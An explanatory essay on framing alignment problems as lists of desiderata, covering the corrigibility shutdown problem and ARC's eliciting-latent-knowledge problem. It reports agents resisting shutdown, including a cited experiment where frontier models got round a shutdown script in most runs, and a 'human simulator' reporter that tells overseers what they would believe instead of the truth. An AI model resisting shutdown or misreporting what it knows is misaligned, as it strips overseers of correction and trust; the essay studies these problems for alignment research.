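# Stating an open alignment problem as a list of desiderata

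## What a list of desiderata is, and the two best-known examples

A desideratum (plural desiderata) is a property that any acceptable solution to a problem must have. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, researchers state some open problems as lists of desiderata because they cannot yet say what a solution would look like. The two best-known lists concern the shutdown problem and eliciting latent knowledge. The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that switches off on request and does not try to influence whether the request comes. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its developers cannot observe.

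### Posing a problem by the properties of its solution

The idea that a problem amounts to a test for its solutions is about as old as AI research. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Finding a proof in formal logic is well-defined because a mechanical checker can go through the proof line by line. McCarthy added that many worthwhile problems are not well-defined in this sense. Simon examined such problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). His example is an architect who starts designing a house with no definite criterion for telling an acceptable design from an unacceptable one. Simon thought that most problems start out this way, that people give them structure while preparing them for a solver, and that much of the work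 goes into this preparation.

A list of desiderata partly completes that preparation. Someone who only wants "an AI that lets itself be corrected" has no test for a proposal. Once they write down that the AI must shut down when asked, and must not interfere with people's ability to ask, they can check a proposal against those requirements. They still have to define words like "interfere" precisely before anyone could mechanise the check.

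A list of desiderata is weaker than a definition. A shape is a triangle if and only if it fits the definition of a triangle. Desiderata rule out any candidate that lacks a listed property, but a candidate that has them all may still be bad, because whoever wrote the list may have forgotten something. The list also leaves open how to build a system that has the listed properties. For example, "The agent must have no reason to resist shutdown" is a desideratum, while "Compensate the agent, in its own utility, for whatever it loses by shutting down" is a proposed solution. If the compensation scheme fails, the requirement still applies.

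### Why a maximiser resists the off switch

The shutdown list uses the vocabulary of utility functions, which give every outcome a number. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total, which is the action *a* that maximises the sum of p(*o* | *a*) · U(*a*, *o*) over all outcomes *o*.

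Suppose a warehouse agent's utility is the number of parcels it delivers today. It will deliver 100 if left running and none if switched off, and there is a 30% chance that its programmers will press the off button this morning. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If it first spends the time of five deliveries cutting the button's wire, it will deliver 95 for certain. So it cuts the wire, and would do so as long as this took the time of fewer than 30 deliveries. The agent doesn't need to fear death to do this, because being switched off would stop it from delivering parcels.

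Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that the same holds for almost any utility function, since an agent can usually score higher on it by continuing to operate. Understanding the programmers better does not help, because an agent that knows they meant to give it a different goal may still judge the change by its current goal and rate it poorly. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the paper's results follow from expected utility maximisation, with no unusual assumptions about agents.

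How far this applies to real systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals at once, some of them about human wellbeing or human preferences. Staying switched on may serve one goal and damage the rest, so the argument needs premises about the whole set of goals and their weights, and he finds those premises mostly missing. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who infers that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown, but it does less to weaken the shutdown problem as a design problem. A designer who wants assurance has to rule out the incentive in the parcel example, however rare such agents turn out to be. Thorstad's point still matters to the designer, because the rarer the resistance, the less performance it makes sense to give up to prevent it.

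### The five shutdown desiderata

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, which involves more than letting them turn it off. They list four requirements: the agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. The shutdown button is a simplified model of corrigibility that can be studied mathematically, and they did not plan to install literal buttons on machines.

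In the model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N, their first stab at writing down what they want, which they do not trust. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function U, and the five desiderata are requirements on U:

1. U must give the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
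2. U must give it no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U must give it no reason to press the button itself, or to get it pressed in some other way.
4. U must give it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

The ban on causing shutdown is needed because programmers use the button to stop an agent that misbehaves. An agent that strongly prefers to have the button pressed, but cannot reach it, therefore has an incentive to misbehave until they press it. The last item rules out trivial solutions, which are useless designs that meet all the other requirements. For example, a machine that never does anything doesn't resist shutdown, touch the button or build successors, but it also does no useful work.

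The list's verbs also matter, because they concern what U gives the agent reason to do, which is a stricter requirement than one on what the agent manages to do. An agent that wants to stop its programmers, but fails because they blocked every route it tried, does not meet the second item. Soares and colleagues considered adding a penalty for deceiving the programmers, but objected that the agent would still want them to hold false beliefs, and would look for ways to cause those beliefs that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

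This is also why a benchmark score differs from a desideratum. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. These figures measure how often a behaviour occurred in one task, under one wording. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reasonably counts such behaviour as a violation of the shutdown desiderata, since one clear case of subverting a shutdown is enough to break a rule against it. But compliance in a test doesn't establish that a model meets the desiderata. GPT-5 complied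 in those runs, but we don't know what it would do when more was at stake. More varied tests would give better evidence, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any trajectory, the record of an agent's steps through a task, into a shutdown evaluation. Even passing a great many such trials, though, would not prove that a model meets a desideratum.

Soares and colleagues said that a solution must meet "at least" their five requirements, and that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. One of their four marks of corrigibility, the tendency to repair a broken button, has no counterpart among the five requirements. Others have since shortened the list. Thorstad cites a three-item version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (shut down when the button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, otherwise pursue goals competently), but drops the ban on causing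 shutdown from his own version. He sees no reason to assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions are heading for catastrophe.

### The SmartVault

The other list comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a diamond.

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop sophisticated thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences, most too complicated for a person to follow, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges.

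The predicted video can look just as reassuring when the diamond is gone as when it is safe. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let it be taken and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. More cameras would help for a time, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system could fool those too, and partly because they would rather not be in an arms race against their own security system.

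*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts from the observation that the predictor must, in some sense, already have information about any tampering, since it could hardly predict the picture from a tampered camera without it. The paper proposes adding a second output to the model, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes where they can be confident of the right answer, and hope that it keeps answering honestly in scenes they cannot judge.

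Two different reporters would do well in that training. The direct translator answers using the predictor's own model of the world. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into the owner's terms. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It uses the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

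| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: diamond there? | Human simulator: diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fakes the camera feed | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training scenes are all like the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers, so nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. If the people labelling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. A reporter is needed only for scenes like the bottom row.

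*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model of the world rates most probable, so an honest answer can be wrong. If a thief fools the predictor too, the direct translator will wrongly say that the diamond is safe, even though it is working as intended.

### What ARC asks for

ARC's requirements apply to a training method. The baseline is the model that developers would have trained anyway, without considering honesty. A solution must add question-answering to that model while using a similar amount of computation in training and running in similar time. The new model must do its original job about as well as before when nobody is asking it questions, and it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

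The limit on cost is there because of competition. Systems that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may turn out to be very effective. If they do, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them, and an honest version that costs far more may lose out.

Christiano and colleagues ask only for what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear right answer for anyone who understood what was going on. One example is whether the diamond is in the room. If people believed that flu came from bad air, an AI that understood viruses could satisfy ARC without teaching them virology.

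The training method also has to work in the worst case. One coherent story in which it produces a human simulator is enough to rule it out, even if the story is unlikely. An earlier essay, *Desiderata for AI Alignment*, similarly asks, under the heading "secure", for solutions that hold up in the least convenient circumstances, and it invites readers to challenge the strong form of this demand. The invitation is sensible, because much of ELK's difficulty comes from the worst-case condition. Simply training on easy scenes might well work in practice, and Christiano and colleagues themselves call it plausible at first sight.

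The weak point in ARC's list is the word "knows". Christiano and colleagues offer informal signs of knowledge, such as a model doing its main job better because part of its computation tracks the fact in question. They do not expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, an ARC researcher was more comfortable using the definitions to judge a particular counterexample than offering them as formal definitions. That works as long as proposals fail in obvious ways, as the researcher thought they had so far.

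### Three questions for any list

The first question about a proposal is whether it meets the list. The shutdown desiderata constrain a mathematical function, so Soares and colleagues could check candidates by proving theorems about them. ARC's conditions constrain the result of training, and researchers check proposals against them by arguing over described cases. ARC opened this process to outsiders with *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Proposals often meet only part of a list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a construction that meets four of the five shutdown desiderata, with an extension for the one about successors. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) judges that earlier proposals only partly met the five and offers a design meant to meet them all.

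A list of desiderata can also be incomplete. If a proposal meets every desideratum but no sane person would switch it on, the list is missing one. A list can instead include an unreasonable desideratum, one that rules out good solutions or is stronger than anyone needs. Thorstad makes roughly this complaint about the ban on causing shutdown.

Desiderata that are each easy to satisfy may be impossible to satisfy together. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no solution to theirs. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%. An impossibility theorem can prove that no solution exists, but only under the theorem's assumptions. Friedl and Ward's theorem shows that training on feedback about an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. It does not rule out methods that look inside the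 model.

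## Writing the list

The writer of a list of desiderata has to decide what kind of thing each property describes, how strictly it applies, how to exclude useless designs, and which problems to treat as already solved. The shutdown list is a good example of these decisions because Soares and colleagues drafted it in two stages and published both.

### What each property describes

"Corrigibility" first lists four marks of a corrigible agent, which mostly describe conduct. It compares penalizing each kind of bad conduct to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The paper therefore moves the requirement from what the agent does to what it has an incentive to do.

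"Incentive" then needed a definition, and they got one by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Under that assumption, U incentivises action *a* over action *b* exactly when the expected value of U is higher after *a* than after *b*. They also narrowed the subject from correction in general to shutdown. A good deal fell away in the move:

| Mark of corrigibility | What remains of it in the five desiderata |
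|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Item 1 covers turning it off; altering it and assisting drop out |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Items 2 and 3 cover interference with the button |
| Repair broken safety measures, or report them | Nothing |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system as it changes or builds others | Item 4 covers obedience to shutdown commands |
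| (No such mark) | Item 5 adds that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N |

An agent could therefore meet all five desiderata and still lie to its programmers about anything that has no bearing on the button. Limiting the desiderata in this way made it possible to prove theorems about them. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a research problem, as long as nobody later mistakes the five desiderata for the four marks.

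Even the mathematics is somewhat loose. To prove anything about manipulation, Soares and colleagues described it as actions that give up some utility under U_N to lower the chance of a button press. They warn that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible may reassure its programmers, which makes a press less likely, without manipulating anyone.

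Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, qualifies because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. Shutdownability that depends on ignorance gives no assurance about more capable successors, so Thornley restricts the problem to agents powerful enough to interfere. He describes these agents by their preferences, without assuming that a utility function represents them. This allows for an agent that prefers neither of two outcomes and still prefers neither when one of them gets slightly better, a pattern that no single utility function can represent.

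Thornley expects a solution to include conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions lead to shutdownable behaviour, and a way of training agents to satisfy them. ARC's conditions for eliciting latent knowledge apply directly to the training method, so an honest model that nobody knew how to produce would not count as a solution.

An author also has to decide whether the list is meant to guide the designer or to give the machine its goals. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, asked readers to write down their own principles of corrigibility. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered his as guides for people designing a system and warned that some would be dangerous as goals for the system to pursue. "Low impact", from Yudkowsky's own list (reposted as *corrigibility at some small length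 by dath ilan*), shows the danger. It is a sensible thing for a designer to want, but a system told to minimise its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, since a survivor goes on to affect the world.

### How strict each item is

How precisely a design has to satisfy a "must not incentivise" item depends on how hard interference is. The warehouse agent delivers 100 parcels if left running and faces a 30% chance of shutdown. Suppose its programmers credit it with *c* parcels for shutting down when they press the button. Leaving the wire alone is then worth 70 + 0.3*c*. If cutting the wire takes as long as five deliveries, cutting is worth 95, and a credit of 84 is enough to make the agent leave the wire alone. If it takes as long as one delivery, the credit has to be about 97, and if it takes no time, 100. Soares and colleagues note that a rough balance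 is enough when manipulation is hard, but that the balance has to become exact as manipulation gets easier. An author who is worried about very capable agents, which can interfere easily, should write the item for the case where interference takes no effort.

The item on successors does not specify how much work the agent should give up to make sure that the agents it builds obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs", because an agent under that instruction might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. They also note a tension between this item and the one that tells the agent to maximise U_N otherwise. Some of that tension comes from the drafting. If the list specified how much work to give up, or which item comes first, it would at least be clear what a proposal has to achieve.

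A definition can also bring certainty into a desideratum unnoticed. Thornley calls an agent "shutdown-averse" in a given situation if it would deterministically try to prevent the pressing of the button there. This definition suits theorems meant to show how hard the problem is, because the theorems then concern agents that misbehave every time. But requiring only that an agent not be shutdown-averse would be a poor desideratum, because an agent that tried to block the button one time in ten would satisfy it, and no one should deploy such an agent.

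Yudkowsky's list uses probabilities below 1 to limit how hard the agent tries. An animated broom told to fill a cauldron should treat a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron as no worse than 99.99%, or it may flood the workshop trying to raise the probability. The agent should also stop and raise an error if its plan still depends on a possibility whose probability has dropped below 0.0001%. The 2015 list contains no such limit, and its last item uses the word "maximise".

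### Keeping out the agent that does nothing

The fifth desideratum on the 2015 list is the first that requires the agent to be useful. To see which desiderata a useless agent meets, one can write down its utility function in the paper's model, where the agent acts twice. Let U be 1 if the agent does nothing at the first step and shuts down at the second, and 0 otherwise.

This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, as the first item requires. It scores 1 whether or not anyone presses, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press, and it meets the second and third items. It would lose its only point by building a successor, so it builds none and meets the fourth. Only the requirement to maximise U_N excludes it. A simpler design, in which U is always 0, fails the first item because shutting down scores no better than carrying on.

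One reason to include usefulness on the list is to exclude such designs. Thornley gives another, similar to ARC's reason for limiting overhead. If the best anyone can offer is an agent that shuts down reliably but does little else, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't shut down reliably.

The writer of the list also has to decide how much usefulness to ask for. Thornley requires only that the agent "pursue goals competently", which allows a design that gives up some performance. For most purposes, this seems better than requiring the agent to reach the exact maximum of U_N, since the programmers in the 2015 model don't trust U_N in the first place.

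Wentworth went further and accepted that a system following all his principles "probably won't do anything directly useful, at least not at first". Such a system raises an error and shuts down whenever it encounters a potential problem. He thought the errors would make its builders less confused. A rock still fails his list because it can't produce the informative errors he requires.

### What to take for granted

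The 2015 paper assumes that U_S, the function that rewards shutting down, has already been written, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. Suppose the agent is halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal comes. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days.

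Thornley's formal model instead assumes that pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately. His first requirement therefore holds by construction, and he can use his theorems to study whether the agent interferes with the pressing. He also assumes that all humans want the same things, though he says this is false. Yudkowsky assumes the most, because he wrote his list for a fictional civilisation in a novel, dath ilan, which knows far more about AI than ours. Its engineers can easily build a switch that the machine will not try to get pressed. They also ask for off-switches in everything the machine designs and every strategy it adopts, so that stopping one machine also stops any others it has set going.

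Background assumptions of this sort affect positive and negative results differently. Assuming that U_S is given makes the designer's task easier. If no design works with U_S, none works without it, so the assumption does not weaken an impossibility proof, but a successful design still needs somebody to write U_S. Assuming that the agent maximises a single utility function rules out some candidate designs. An impossibility proved under that assumption may not hold without it, and Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may mean abandoning utility maximisation. An author would do well to state both kinds of assumption next to the list and say which kind each one is.

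### The lists compared

Yudkowsky asked for principles to build into a limited machine that carries out one task without destroying the world. His own answer has fifteen, plus a sixteenth that dath ilan's engineers consider unwise to attempt in a hurry. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote fifteen in about 40 minutes, and Wentworth spent two or three hours on his answer. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* later explained Kulveit's principles at more length.

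| | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Yudkowsky | Kulveit | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | When someone presses the button | When someone presses the button | Also covers its machines and plans | No direct item; fast external watchdogs | Must not avoid it |
| Causing its own shutdown | Forbidden | Forbidden | Treated as solved | One item makes non-existence the AI's ultimate goal | Required at any potential problem |
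| Successors | Must obey shutdown commands | Not mentioned | Must have off-switches | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Usefulness | Maximise U_N | Competent pursuit of goals | One bounded task | Task leads to the AI's own non-existence | Postponed |
| Limits on effects or reasoning | None | None | Many | Costs on resources and on reasoning | Stay within a local region of space and time |
| Reasoning people can follow | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Wanted | Wanted | Wanted |

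Thornley's list is the shortest, and he notes that it leaves out repairing the button, accepting modification and passing these behaviors on to subagents. The last omission may be smaller than it looks, because he counts an agent's copying itself to new servers as a way of preventing shutdown, which his second item partly covers.

Some entries appear on only one of the informal lists. Only Yudkowsky requires that the machine have no conscious experience, which is a moral condition rather than a safety one. Kulveit's list includes tripwires (unrelated parts of the environment that carry a large penalty if the system meddles with them) and a model of the law to keep the system from violating property rights. Kulveit also suggested an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, with the task placed on the simplest route to that goal. A commenter objected that a strong enough AI might destroy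 everything to make sure nobody could ever rebuild it.

Wentworth's most useful addition is a rule for handling conflicts between principles, which the formal lists lack. He points out that his own principles conflict, because a system can't avoid accidental effects outside its local region without reasoning about what lies outside, which he also tells it not to do. When principles conflict, he says to choose a problem on which they don't, or to have the system raise an error.

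Most entries on the informal lists are not desiderata in the strict sense. One example is myopia, Yudkowsky's principle that each part of the system should look only a short way ahead. If someone built a far-sighted system that was safe for other reasons, its far-sightedness would not be a reason to reject it. Myopia is a precaution meant to limit the damage if other things go wrong. One commenter made nearly the same distinction, between features a designer can build in and statements that are probably true of any corrigible AI but give the designer nothing to build, such as "corrigible AI does not try to hypnotize you". The hypnosis statement is the better desideratum, but Yudkowsky was asking for features a designer can build in.

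This makes the informal lists hard to rank. In a comment under Udell (2022), *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, Thomas Kwa compared the lists by Yudkowsky, Kulveit and Wentworth. He attributed most of the difference to taste and found none clearly superior. With the formal lists, one can at least describe an agent that satisfies one list but not the other, and then argue about whether anybody would want that agent.

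### One disposition or many items

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the ELK report, rejected Yudkowsky's challenge. In the discussion under the post, he wrote that a list of corrigibility principles approaches the question at the wrong level of abstraction, and that he didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of aspects like "shuts down when asked". He wanted to know what makes a system corrigible, whether in how people produce it or in how it operates.

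Christiano's example is a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner can admit it, tidy up silently, try feebly to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. The owner's rating falls from the first option to the third, then jumps at the fourth because the owner no longer knows what happened. Christiano sees the same pattern with off-switches and tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning. Honest behaviour and successful deception both score well, while the half-measures between them score badly. He takes this as a sign that corrigibility is one real distinction and that the items on the list are only illustrations of it. But he concedes that he cannot define a space of behaviours in which honest behaviour and successful deception are actually disconnected.

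*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes the single disposition. The agent should reason about itself as its programmers do, recognizing that it is incomplete, that its design may contain errors, and that it is good for an outside force to be trying to correct them. Ordinary uncertainty about its goals would not be enough, since a capable agent might dismantle the programmers to learn what they want, update on the result and carry on. If the disposition has a simple core, aliens building a corrigible AI would arrive at the same one, and the separate properties would all follow from it. It would also cover anything left off a list. Under Yudkowsky's sixteenth principle, the machine would understand corrigibility well enough to invent the missing pieces itself.

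The main objection to lists is that an author can only list the failures that came to mind, and a designer who works through them one by one is likely to patch each one separately, like adding the refrigerating element to the toaster. A capable agent can then look for a failure that has no patch.

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, is optimistic that training can produce corrigibility. He thinks an AI can learn fairly easily that people want their robot to turn off when they press the off-button. He also thinks a roughly corrigible agent would help make itself and its successors more corrigible. He pictures this as a broad basin that systems roll into, so the first attempt need not be exact. He gives roughly 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

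In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Harms treats corrigibility as the simple source of obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and willingness to be shut down. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued that a useful goal with corrigibility added to it is fragile. Thornley's list and the 2015 list both add corrigibility to a useful goal.

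In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute, doubts that attempting the proposal would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early try. Harms later published an account of serious flaws in the original work, while still holding that the approach is right. One flaw concerns the basin. Two systems can be equally close to corrigible in their behavior but built very differently, so the last small improvement might require a whole new architecture.

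Another flaw is in the mathematics. Harms had proposed that the AI maximise people's power, defined as how well things turn out by a person's values when their actions express those values, minus how well they turn out when their actions express other, randomly drawn values. An AI can increase this difference by lowering the subtracted part. Harms found that the formula rewards an AI that obeys in the hypothetical case where a person's actions don't match their values and ruins the world in the ordinary case where they do.

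It is also unclear which single disposition people mean. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* offers a different candidate, in which a thing is corrigible exactly to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool, like a screwdriver. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) still list five characteristics of their single target, presumably so that readers can recognise it.

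The reply to this objection is that people can check each item on a list separately. Nayebi takes the five desiderata of 2015 as a definition and builds an agent with separate utility functions for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. This is close to the item-by-item construction that the objection warns about, and it doesn't guarantee any property that nobody listed. But Nayebi can state a guarantee and prove it, and a critic can say which part fails.

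The Arbital article takes a similar view. Unless someone can formalise the central principle and check it, the article considers it unwise to rely on a trained version without many specific safeguards, such as a dependable suspend button, and would keep the principle as a second line of defence. Christiano disagrees, because he expects the disposition to shape how the agent reasons rather than to be a rule it might reinterpret as it gets smarter. But he grants that a learned disposition is subject to the ordinary failures of machine learning, which seems reason enough to keep the list. Harms's formula shows why, since other researchers had read it without noticing the fault, which emerged only when Harms worked through a toy problem.

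## Checking a proposal by proof: the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues checked their list on a toy problem small enough to work through by hand. They tried two ways of combining U_N, the programmers' untrusted first attempt at a goal, with U_S, the function that rewards shutting down, and proved theorems about how the resulting agents would behave. Neither agent met all five desiderata. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) later offered a proof that a different agent meets all five, but readers have disagreed about whether it does.

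### The three-step model

The agent first takes one action. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that tells it which they did, perhaps along with other facts, such as how a coin landed. The agent then takes a second action. The model gives a probability for each observation after each first action, so the agent can influence the button only through its first action. However, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 post that reuses the model, points out that one "action" may be a large bundle of smaller ones, including launching child agents.

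The agent plans backwards. After a first action *a* and an observation *o*, it will take the second action *b* that makes U highest. Knowing this, it scores each first action *a* by the sum of p(*o*; *a*) · U(*a*, *o*, *b*) over all observations *o*, and takes the one with the highest sum.

This lets us check the desiderata with arithmetic. We can tell whether U gives the agent a reason to prevent a press by comparing the sum for an action that makes a press less likely with the sum for an ordinary action.

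### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, where U_S gives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down and less for anything else. This meets item 1, since shutting down is the best action after a press. On its own, U_S would represent the same preferences for any *c* greater than the reward for carrying on. In the combined function, the size of *c* matters because it sets how much utility under U_N is equivalent to a shutdown.

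Suppose the agent can choose among three first actions. It can just do its work, which is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, with a 0.5 chance of a press. It can manipulate the programmers into leaving the button alone, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1 but takes effort, so its work is worth only 9. Or it can spend the same effort provoking them to press it, which raises the chance to 0.9.

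| First action | Expected utility | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | **10** | 11 |
| Prevent the press | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c* | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Cause the press | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | **11.7** |

The agent prefers preventing the press to ordinary work if 8.1 + 0.1*c* > 5 + 0.5*c*. That means 3.1 > 0.4*c*, so *c* is below 7.75. It prefers causing the press to ordinary work if 0.9 + 0.9*c* > 5 + 0.5*c*. That means 0.4*c* > 4.1, so *c* is above 10.25. Between those two values, it leaves the programmers alone.

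Soares and colleagues proved this in general. If an action gives up some utility under U_N to make a press less likely, the agent will prefer it to the default once *c* is low enough. If an action gives up some utility to make a press more likely, the agent will prefer it once *c* is high enough. A low reward therefore violates item 2 and a high one violates item 3.

As with the warehouse agent's credit, the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulation. If it loses *k* instead of 1, the same calculation gives a range from 10 − 2.25*k* to 10 + 0.25*k*. This is 9.775 to 10.025 when *k* is 0.1, and 9.9775 to 10.0025 when *k* is 0.01. When *k* is 0, only 10 is safe. The range is asymmetric because the agent loses *k* only if the button stays unpressed. An agent that tries to prevent a press will probably lose *k*, while one that tries to provoke a press will probably shut down and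 receive *c* in full.

In this example the programmers could set *c* to 10, the most the agent can get under U_N with the button unpressed. But they would have to know that figure when they built the agent, and it would have to stay the same. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. If the agent's prospects in our example improve so that ordinary work is worth 20 and work after manipulation 19, while *c* stays at 10, ordinary work scores 15 and preventing the press scores 18.1. If its prospects fall to 5 and 4, ordinary work scores 7.5 and causing the press scores 9.4.

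The fixed reward also does not help satisfy item 4, on successors, because the agent receives *c* for switching itself off even if a machine it built at the first step is still running.

### Utility indifference

The second proposal, utility indifference, makes the agent do the balancing itself. Soares and colleagues adapted it from a technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors. If nobody presses the button, U is still U_N. If somebody does, U is U_S plus a correction *f* that depends on the agent's first action:

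*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*]

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected under U_N if the button had not been pressed, so the agent loses nothing when the button is pressed. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, so it gains nothing either.

If shutting down is worth 3 under U_S in the same three-action example, the correction after ordinary work is 10 − 3 = 7, so a press brings 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. After either kind of manipulation, the correction is 9 − 3 = 6, so the agent gets 9 whether or not anyone presses. The probabilities of a press no longer matter, and the agent chooses ordinary work because 10 is more than 9. It would do the same if shutting down were worth 300.

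The agent's first action fixes *f*, and adding the same number to the value of every remaining option doesn't change which one is best. This resolves the apparent circularity in the definition, where *f* depends on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains *f*. It also means that after a press the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S maximiser would (Theorem 3), which meets item 1.

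Theorem 4 generalises the example. It shows that, of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with higher expected U_N given that the button isn't pressed, so it won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. This implies Theorem 5, which says that before the observation the agent acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, and that if nobody does, it continues to maximise U_N. Soares and colleagues count this as meeting item 5, at least on a suitable reading of "maximise U_N otherwise".

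Theorem 6 shows that the agent fails item 4. Suppose it is about to write software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. Plain software is worth 10 under U_N. Software that also safely halts the machines when someone presses the button takes slightly longer to write, so it is worth 9.99. U_S gives 0 if the machines halt after a press and −1,000 if they keep going.

| | Plain software | Software that obeys the button |
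|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 9.99 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 | 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 9.99 |

The agent writes the plain software. Raising the penalty to a million would not change its choice, because the correction would grow by the same amount. An agent built this way will not give up anything to keep its successors shutdownable, since it expects full compensation for any loss in its U_S score if they keep running.

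*Human Control* (2023) finds the same weakness by asking what one would have to assume for utility indifference to work. Under the paper's assumptions, an indifferent agent follows shutdown instructions and benefits the user. One assumption is that whatever the agent does at the first step, it will be able to obey at the second. Another is that indifference leaves the human vigilant and still able to shut down everything, including subagents. The theorem is legitimate, but it assumes much of what item 4 was supposed to secure. The paper also gives an example in which the agent's first action can destroy its ability to obey, and there utility indifference produces an agent that doesn't follow the instruction.

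### The coin and the arm

Theorem 4 does not show that the agent meets items 2 and 3, the bans on preventing and causing a press, although it seems to. Soares and colleagues found this using a coin toss.

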